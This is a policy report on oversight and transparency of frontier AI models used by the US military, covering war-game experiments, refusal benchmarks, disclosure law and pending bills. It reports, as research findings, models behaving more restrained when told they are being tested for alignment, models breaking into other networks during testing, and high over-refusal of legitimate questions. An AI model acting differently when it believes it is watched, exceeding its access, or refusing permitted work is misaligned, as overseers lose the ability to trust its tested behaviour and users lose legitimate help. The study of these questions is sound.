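People can notice things that a filter misses. An OpenAI engineer working beside a targeting team might know where the data came from and whether an officer reviewed the model's suggestions. OpenAI also promised to keep safety researchers with security clearances involved, who could look for patterns across many requests.

Even people with a security clearance are supposed to see only what their work requires, so an engineer who fixes a slow search tool may learn nothing about the operation it supports. Forward-deployed engineers are also there to help the customer use the model, which gives them little reason to look for violations. Nor does the customer have much reason to show them any.

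An engineer who saw a violation might not be able to tell the people who could act on it. Giving classified information to someone without a clearance is generally a crime, even if that person is the engineer's chief executive. Some senior managers are probably cleared, because the government normally requires it before granting a company a facility clearance like Anthropic's, but even they would need an official reason to know the details. The engineer could perhaps recommend ending the contract without explaining why, but it would be hard for the company to give up a major customer on that basis. Senators have asked about internal reporting.

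According to Parloff, the government's lawyer said in July that the contractor had grown concerned merely because the Anthropic executive asked about the operation, and that it was not an executive's place to question how or why the military was using the company's technology. The lawyer also said Michael doubted whether classified details were safe. If OpenAI's engineers told its executives about a possible violation, the executives would probably have to ask the Pentagon a similar question, knowing that it had counted Anthropic's as a reason for distrust.

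## Experiments on how models behave in military tasks

Neither the developers nor the Pentagon has published test results for the models that run on military networks. The nearest substitute is a few public experiments in which researchers give the ordinary version of a model a military problem and record what it does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested models for legal risk and moral harm in simulated military decisions, and noted that few such tests existed. Researchers published several more in 2026.

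### War games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, each run by a copy of the same model. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

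All five models escalated early, often suddenly, and none reliably de-escalated. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and about 0.2% or less of those chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept.

At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta restricted military use of their models, so the experiment mostly concerned a possible future use. Armed forces now use much more capable models, and researchers test them in longer games or with many more repetitions.

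In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military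 targets".

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

The rules of the game probably explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won, so conceding usually meant losing territory. The experiment is good evidence that these models have no firm aversion to using nuclear weapons in a game, but weak evidence of how often they would advise an officer to use them.

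### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler format with far more repetition. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, which sells AI for military planning. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them crises, with real countries as the decision-makers. In each crisis, the model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers across all scenarios.

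In the crises, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once could not know that a second attempt might produce different advice. An agency could reduce this variation by changing the model's settings, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

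The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

The language of the prompt can change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a board game. The model's side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 attempts in English and 17% in Japanese.

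In another scenario, where Claude's side was already winning, Touchent kept the question in English but told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese, so differences in translation can't fully explain the gap. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched nearly every time in every language. An English-only test could therefore be a poor guide to how Claude would behave for a Japanese-speaking ally.

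### When a person makes the decision

One could object that these experiments are weak evidence about real military use. Nothing was at stake in the games, and no officer was there to reject bad advice. Jensen and colleagues themselves say that multiple-choice questions do not approximate how anyone would use a model.

The objection is valid for the headline rates, since Payne's games don't show that a model on a military network would recommend a nuclear strike 95% of the time. It is less convincing against the comparisons within each experiment. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question or switches language, there is no obvious reason why real stakes would make it more consistent.

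In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a simplified test of whether an officer would catch bad advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within a few seconds. Participants then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after advice from the AI 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. The rate of changed answers is an imperfect measure of overreliance, because changing to a correct answer is not a mistake.

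In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

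The paper also says that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem in itself. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials is close to what one would expect if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and keeping that answer did not mean rejecting the advice.

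Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description of the testing is accurate. An officer using a model on a classified network would need similar information about its testing.

These results are mildly encouraging about human supervision, but the task was much easier to supervise than a frontier model's usual work. In the easy rounds, participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture, whereas an officer reading an AI's summary of intelligence reports may not have read the reports. The experiment also could not measure whether people notice what an AI leaves out.

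### Refusals

A model can also fail an officer by refusing to answer. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first test of how often models refuse legitimate military questions. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 realistic questions, which the researchers used to test 31 public models and three military ones.

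Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98% of the questions, the highest rate of any model, and GPT-5.2 refused 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60%, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each refused 45%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 gave evasive answers to another 13% of the questions.

These rates don't apply to military work in general, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model might classify as unsafe. A logistics clerk would presumably see far fewer refusals. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, so the company benefits if public models look unsuitable.

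FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals can endanger a mission, because military work is inherently violent and soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. The argument is persuasive for the questions they tested. If a bomb-disposal officer needs to know how a roadside bomb is usually triggered, refusing to answer protects nobody and may get the officer killed.

But they want military models to refuse nothing, which is much harder to defend. A model's tendency to refuse might also stop an officer from using it to compile the home addresses of American protesters. On a classified network where the developer cannot see requests or run its own filters, this tendency may be the only developer safeguard that still works. It is as crude as a filter, but without it the only protection left is the customer's own rules and supervision.

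A useful test would measure both how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how often it refuses requests it should refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues measured only the first, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's disputed contract document has the same weakness because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.

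### Do public results hold for a government model?

GPT-5.2 took part in four of these experiments, and its results are difficult to reconcile.

| Experiment | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a nuclear crisis | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |
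| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game | Launched in 93–100% of attempts, depending on the scenario and language |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer soldiers' questions | Refused 95% |

GPT-5.2 might seem reckless, restrained or uselessly cautious, depending on which of these studies one reads. If a public model's behavior can vary this much between tasks, its results are an uncertain guide to how a government version with different training, instructions, tools and safeguards would behave.

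Telling models that they are being tested for alignment can make them much less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models.

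The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what answer the researcher wanted, and Chupilkin does not claim that they were deceptive. Even so, a model that recognises a safety test may look more restrained than it would be in use. An officer's request would not normally include such a sentence, and the standing instructions on a military system might push the model towards less restraint.

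Differences in training can matter just as much. In Rivera's simulation, GPT-4-Base ordered nuclear strikes, while the safety-trained GPT-4 never did. The label "military" is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, since one of EdgeRunner's own military models refused 34% of the veterans' questions and another refused 97%.

The surrounding software and settings can change the results too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response to 13% of those questions, probably because of filters that a military customer might not use. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the questions when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned first. None of the experiments gave a model the documents and tools it would have inside Maven, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing any such system separately. The nuclear experiments did not test Grok, one of the models Maven now uses.

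Outsiders would need to know several things to apply a public result to a government model, including which public version the model came from and whether the developer had retrained it. They would also need to know its settings, the general content of its standing instructions, the tools and documents it can use, and which filters are still running. Much of this could be published without revealing an operation, although the exact instructions and filter rules might help an adversary.

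A simpler approach would be to give the public and government versions the same test and publish the difference. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and prompts, so a developer or agency could start with those. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and government models do not have public system cards either. The bill that Vincent described would require large contractors to tell the Pentagon about "concerning" model behaviour, which is different from publishing test results that outsiders can compare with those of the public version. Testers would need to repeat the comparison whenever the developer replaced the model or the agency changed its instructions.

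## What the law requires and what legislators have asked for

No law seems to require a developer or an agency to publish a comparison of a model's public and government versions. California, New York and the European Union have transparency laws for frontier developers, but these laws largely leave out military and intelligence use. Most other disclosure duties in US law require reporting to a committee or an inspector rather than to the public.

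### Transparency laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Before a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

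SB 53 has no general exemption for government customers. Read literally, it would require a developer to publish a report if it substantially retrained a model for an intelligence agency and then delivered it. No developer appears to have published such a report. Readers might learn little from one, because it would not have to include limits negotiated with a single customer, which are not "generally applicable", and developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or national security. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have to report that its model helped plan a lawful bombing that killed sixty people.

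New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to the California law, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It seems no more likely than the California law to reveal how a government customer uses a model.

The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" matters because frontier models are general-purpose. Mistral must still publish a summary of the training data for a model it sells to everyone, even if the French army also uses that model, but the Act does not cover the army's use of it. The Act would apply if a police force used the same model to investigate burglaries. However, police uses that the Act classifies as high-risk will go in a non-public part of the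 EU's database.

### Freedom of information

Anyone can request US agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts. The act does not cover a company's own files. Of its nine exemptions, the two most relevant here are Exemption 1, for properly classified information, and Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government.

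Exemption 4 became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Companies previously had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Now it is generally enough to show that they keep the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies normally let a company object before releasing its information.

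Together, the two exemptions can remove nearly everything of interest from a document. Suppose a contract specifies that a model on a classified network will answer a particular command's questions about explosives, and describes the filter that permits this. The Pentagon could withhold the identities of the network and the command under Exemption 1, and the description of the filter under Exemption 4. It must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, but that might be only a heading, as with the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract.

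A company that publishes a contract clause can no longer call it confidential, so OpenAI's decision to quote its contract should make those sentences harder to withhold under Exemption 4. But a company cannot declassify information the government has classified. And where even the existence of a record is secret, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

### What committees and inspectors can demand

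The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. The agencies must also provide material the committees request, with due regard for protecting exceptionally sensitive secrets. A committee could therefore ask the NSA which models it uses, what for, and what has gone wrong. Oversight of military operations, including airstrikes, falls mainly to the armed services committees.

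These powers have an effect only when someone uses them. Committees can issue subpoenas, but normally only with the majority's support, and members are not allowed to repeat classified answers in public. Legislators outside the committee may never learn that it asked for information.

The Pentagon's inspector general has a general right to see the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. An inspector investigating a strike could in principle collect Palantir's logs, the cloud provider's records and the results of any OpenAI filter, which is more than any developer could assemble. The defense secretary can block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence matters on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. Inspectors general often publish unclassified versions of their findings, so this is one of the few closed channels that regularly produce something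 the public can read. This oversight depends on the inspector's independence, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

### Protection for cleared employees

Federal law bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of law related to a contract or a substantial danger to public safety. This gives some protection to an OpenAI engineer who sees a model misused on a classified network and reports it to a permitted recipient. Permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general, and company managers responsible for investigating misconduct, but not journalists.

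The law protects against retaliation but does not lift the ban on sharing classified information with executives who lack clearance. The engineer could, however, take a classified concern to a cleared inspector. The law refers to contractors and grantees, so there is some doubt about whether it applies to companies with "other transaction" agreements, the flexible type that OpenAI signed.

Separate rules for intelligence agency work also prohibit retaliation against contractors' employees, and they let an employee take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general. SB 53 protects some developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it excludes lawful federal activity, so it is poorly suited to most military cases.

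### Nine questions from six senators

On 25 March 2026, six Democratic senators asked developers and cloud companies about matters that these laws leave in the dark. The letters, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published, went to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft AI, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand. The senators asked each company for answers by 3 April:

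1. Which models has the company supplied to the Pentagon, including its combat support agencies, and on which networks?
2. Has anyone trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans, and with what results?
3. Does the contract require a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises an autonomous attack?
4. Does it include enforceable protections against unlawful bulk surveillance of Americans, and which laws do they cite?
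5. What other controls does the company ensure, such as testing, audits and monitoring?
6. When would the company go along with unlawful use?
7. Can cleared engineers alert uncleared executives to possible misuse?
8. When would the company tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and does the contract restrict this?
9. Does the company's usage policy give it special power to oversee or impede military decisions?

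Neither the companies nor the senators appear to have published any replies. Some companies may have replied privately, and the senators invited them in the first question to send classified details by courier. But Senator Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the contract terms in July, so any replies had not satisfied her.

OpenAI had already partly answered the third and fourth questions by quoting its contract's clauses on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's May announcement partly answered the first by naming companies and networks, but not models. A full answer would have revealed more, because the combat support agencies include the NSA, which OpenAI said would not use its services.

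The seventh and eighth questions are the most useful because they concern procedures that a company could describe without revealing an operation. The sixth is nearly useless, since no company would admit that it would accept unlawful use. The ninth is awkward for any company that wants to keep the Pentagon's business, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic partly for supposedly wanting this kind of power. But a company that denied having any such power would weaken its own claims about safeguards.

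The letters had no legal force. The senators wrote that "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules rests with Congress, and presented the companies' own safeguards as a reasonable measure in the meantime. Mark Warner is also the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he can seek answers privately. He may have written publicly because private inquiries were not producing answers, or because he wanted the companies to answer on the record.

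### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress makes most of its rules on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence policy law. In the table, the "defence committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. None of these provisions appears to require publication.

| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports what | To whom |
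|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act: AI assessment framework | Law; framework due June 2027 | A Pentagon team gives briefings on major milestones | Defence committees |
| 2026 act: AI steering committee | Law; report due 31 January 2027 | Senior officials report on policy for advanced AI and on adversaries' plans | Congress |
| 2026 act: weapons waivers | Law | The Pentagon explains each waiver of its autonomous weapons directive within 30 days | Defence committees |
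| 2025 act: weapons approvals | Law until the end of 2029 | The Pentagon reports each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys | Defence committees |
| 2027 bill: Senate committee text | Pending | Systems keep records of target selection; a repository collects incidents | Apparently only the Pentagon |
| 2027 bill: House committee text | Pending | The Pentagon updates its policy and identifies responsible commanders | Apparently nobody outside the Pentagon |
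| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Pending | Large AI contractors report on security, incidents and model behaviour | The Pentagon |

The assessment framework in the 2026 act comes closest to covering everyday use of frontier models. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon team must set standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, and create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. The Pentagon would then have something like the list that civilian agencies publish, but for internal use only.

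The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and by then developers will probably have replaced the models it uses today. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year and isn't used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil would easily qualify, but an assistant that sixty planners use to prepare raids might not. The threshold is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess those.

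The steering committee, co-chaired by the deputy defense secretary, must produce a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including safeguards to preserve human decision-making. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It had to be set up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. This is only weak evidence that the deadline was missed, because the Pentagon did not have to announce the committee. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the committee in March.

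The waiver notices are the most likely to be published eventually, because each must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Each notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. The Pentagon does not have to tell the committees if it later extends a waiver. An act from two years earlier also requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the autonomous weapons directive, so the committees should hear about the revision that was due in September. Neither the directive nor these duties cover a language model that only summarises reports.

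The Senate Armed Services Committee's text of the 2027 bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase more fully than the directive does, according to the Arms Control Association. Covered systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of the data and logic they use to select targets. The bill would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose a nuclear weapon's target, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

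The targeting records could be valuable after a strike like the one in Minab if they showed which files the system had used and how old those files were. Recording a language model's "logic" is harder, because the reasons it gives for an answer may not be what produced it. A full log of the exchange would be more reliable. The incident repository would include near misses, which the press hardly ever reports. But the Pentagon could keep both the targeting records and the repository private unless Congress or an inspector asked for them.

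The Senate text would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the Senate text's surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, including Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act. The Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) lists the judiciary committees among the "appropriate committees", along with the intelligence and armed services committees. That could matter because the judiciary committees handle much of surveillance law.

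The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. It is less detailed than the Senate's text, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. This would bring the rules much closer to what language models do in a system like Maven.

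**The Banks–Gillibrand bill.** In October, Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. As Vincent describes it, the companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding them material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their earlier information was still accurate and complete.

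Vincent presents the bill as a way to enforce transparency about the military's use of AI. This overstates what the bill does, since the listed disclosures are about the contractors: who has access to their weights, how they protect their models, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. The list does not clearly cover an officer's misuse of a properly working model.

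The threshold could also be hard to apply. A contract's ceiling can be far above the value listed in procurement records, as with OpenAI's, so whether a developer was covered could depend on which figure the Pentagon used. A developer that supplied the military only through Palantir might have no direct deal to count toward the threshold.

Similar language may become law through the annual act. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's text, has a section on insider threat reporting by large AI contractors, and Banks has described his proposal as part of that legislation, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A House amendment on the same subject, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much weaker. Its guidance for contractors is voluntary, and the only report it requires is an unclassified one from the Pentagon to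 the defence committees by July 2028.

The 2027 defense authorization bill has stalled for reasons that have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran, in a vote of 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212, after Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to finish the bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026), and there is no sign that it has done so since.

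Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the human judgment provisions, which came largely from a Democratic bill, so that text has a reasonable chance of surviving. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That control would let their committees subpoena the answers that the six senators could only request.

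## Arguments over who should be told what

Who is entitled to know how the military uses frontier models determines how far the committees should press for answers and how much of what they learn should reach the public. Much of the public argument in 2026 has instead been about who may set limits on that use. An official who is right that companies shouldn't set the limits can still owe the public an account of what those limits are.

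### The positions

Pentagon officials argue that elected government should set the limits on military use of AI. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," Emil Michael told reporters in February, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He objected to any one company adding policies beyond what Congress had passed. Michael wanted safeguards "tuned for military applications" and mentioned a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

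The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose which missions it could fly. He asks Anthropic's supporters to imagine a later administration whose AI supplier refuses to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the Pentagon, shares part of this view. She told The Intercept she was worried that companies were making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations".

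Officials seem to have explained their case for secrecy less fully. It appears mainly in their reasons for redacting contracts, which are military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The military case for secrecy is that an enemy who knows which model a command relies on, and for what, can look for ways to mislead the command, for instance by planting reports written to confuse the model.

Anthropic's position is narrower than its opponents suggest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. But he thought that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that his company could refuse them and explain why in public. He told CBS News that developers "are the ones who see this technology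 on the front line", as the online magazine Pirate Wires reported. By this reasoning, a developer should disclose what its technology can't do, just as a manufacturer should say that its crane can't lift ten tonnes before anyone tries. This supports Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance.

Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike President Trump. A public refusal can be good advertising, which is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but legislators can still learn from them.

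OpenAI argues that close cooperation protects better than published rules. A public limit does little if nobody can detect a breach, so OpenAI relies on its own filters and on cleared engineers and safety researchers. It said the only good way forward was "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and that it had stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. It also expected to join a Pentagon working group with other developers and cloud providers, which could discuss problems that no company could raise in public. Altman also said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Fortune (2026). Cooperation is a reasonable way to catch violations, but cleared staff can't publish what they see, so everyone else has to take the result on trust.

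Khlaaf doesn't think the companies have earned that trust. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, she called letting AI companies decide which risks are acceptable a "subversion of democratic processes" and said independent assessment would serve the public better. She pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies should help design the military's safeguards. Her example also supports some self-reporting, because the companies themselves disclosed the break-ins, but independent assessors would add most where a company has a reason to withhold information.

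### Does democratic authority justify secrecy?

Michael's account of democracy starts with Congress writing bills, but Congress can't write sensible bills about uses it doesn't know about. Five months after he gave that account, Senator Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the contract terms.

The Pentagon's best reply is that voters delegate decisions about secret matters, such as a submarine's patrol route, to elected legislators, who let small committees see the secrets. This is a good argument for telling the committees a great deal and the public much less, at least about operations. It is a weaker argument for withholding general rules. Every member of Congress can vote on the annual defence bill, but most don't sit on the committees that receive classified answers, so they may have to judge whether the bill should forbid models from ranking targets without knowing whether current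 rules allow it.

The regulations Michael cited have the same problem. The Pentagon's January strategy treats testing, security authorisation and contracting steps as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a critique of the strategy. If officials can waive a rule without telling anyone outside the department, a voter who reads the rule can't tell whether it still applies to the military. Michael's argument therefore gives at least Congress a strong claim to know about the waivers.

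Rozenshtein largely accepts the Pentagon's premise about who should decide, but he wants more disclosure. He thinks Congress should specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must build into them, and should require reports that let the public see how the military uses AI. He also predicted that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government for long because the government would buy from another company, which it did. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urges Congress to put limits in the 2027 defence bill.

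Democratic authority is a strong reason not to let Amodei or Altman make the final decision on a military operation, but it does not justify hiding the rules, because voters can't hold officials to rules they have never seen.

### How much does operational secrecy cover?

Some details need to be kept secret. If the Pentagon had published its planners' questions about Caracas in December 2025, Maduro might have left before the raid.

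Anthropic and the military have both already published broad categories of use. Amodei's February statement listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly complained about that list. Central Command has described using AI to manage data during the war in Iran.

One serious objection to disclosure is that harmless facts can be revealing when combined. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the names of researchers it had used. The objection is strongest against narrow or frequent disclosures. If one command published monthly figures and its requests for Persian translation suddenly tripled, Iran might guess that an attack was coming. A yearly total for the whole department would reveal much less.

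Policy exceptions can be described in similarly general terms. In June 2024 Anthropic described the kinds of work its exceptions allowed without naming any agency. Foreign governments presumably already assumed that American agencies analyse foreign intelligence, so they learned little from the announcement. They could learn more if an exception named the unit it covered.

Incident counts also look safe to publish if they are broad enough. The US armed forces publish figures on serious aircraft accidents, even though these reveal something about the state of their fleets. They could likewise publish how often model errors affect operations each year, but they should not describe a particular flaw until it is fixed.

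The type of contract is easier to justify disclosing, since it reveals nothing about a mission. The legal site Lawfare argued that outsiders need to know it to assess whether a developer's red lines are enforceable. Some of this secrecy may protect the Pentagon's bargaining position more than its operations. Google and OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that officials were playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Buyers' legitimate interest in private bargaining is a better reason to withhold prices than to withhold limits on surveillance.

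### Precedents for partial disclosure

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, American technology companies fought for the right to publish how many national security requests they received for users' data. In 2015, Congress allowed them to publish these numbers in bands. For example, a company can publish one yearly total in bands of 100, starting with 0–99, or more detail in wider bands.

Because companies report requests in bands, one that received none can publish the same figure as one that received 99. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. The totals also leave out data that agencies buy from brokers.

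OpenAI could use the same method to report how many requests its filters flagged on classified networks. But where a developer can't see the requests, the agency or its cloud provider would have to supply the figure.

The US government must notify Congress of large foreign arms sales, and many of the notices are public. A notice typically lists the buyer, the weapons, the estimated price and the main contractor. Governments can therefore disclose a good deal about military purchases without revealing war plans.

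This process largely excludes sales below the legal threshold. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general found 4,221 such transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. Congress has never blocked a sale through its formal disapproval procedure. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to the two countries, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions.

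A similar register for frontier models could list the agency, the product, the type of network and the contract's value. It would need a threshold that the parties couldn't avoid by splitting a contract into small orders. Even a complete register would not show how anyone used a model.

**Closed committees** are the only precedent that gives overseers a way to examine individual operations. Their best-known failure came in March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew about the secret collection of phone records from his work on the intelligence committee, but he could not correct the answer in public. Americans learned about the collection three months later from Snowden's leaks.

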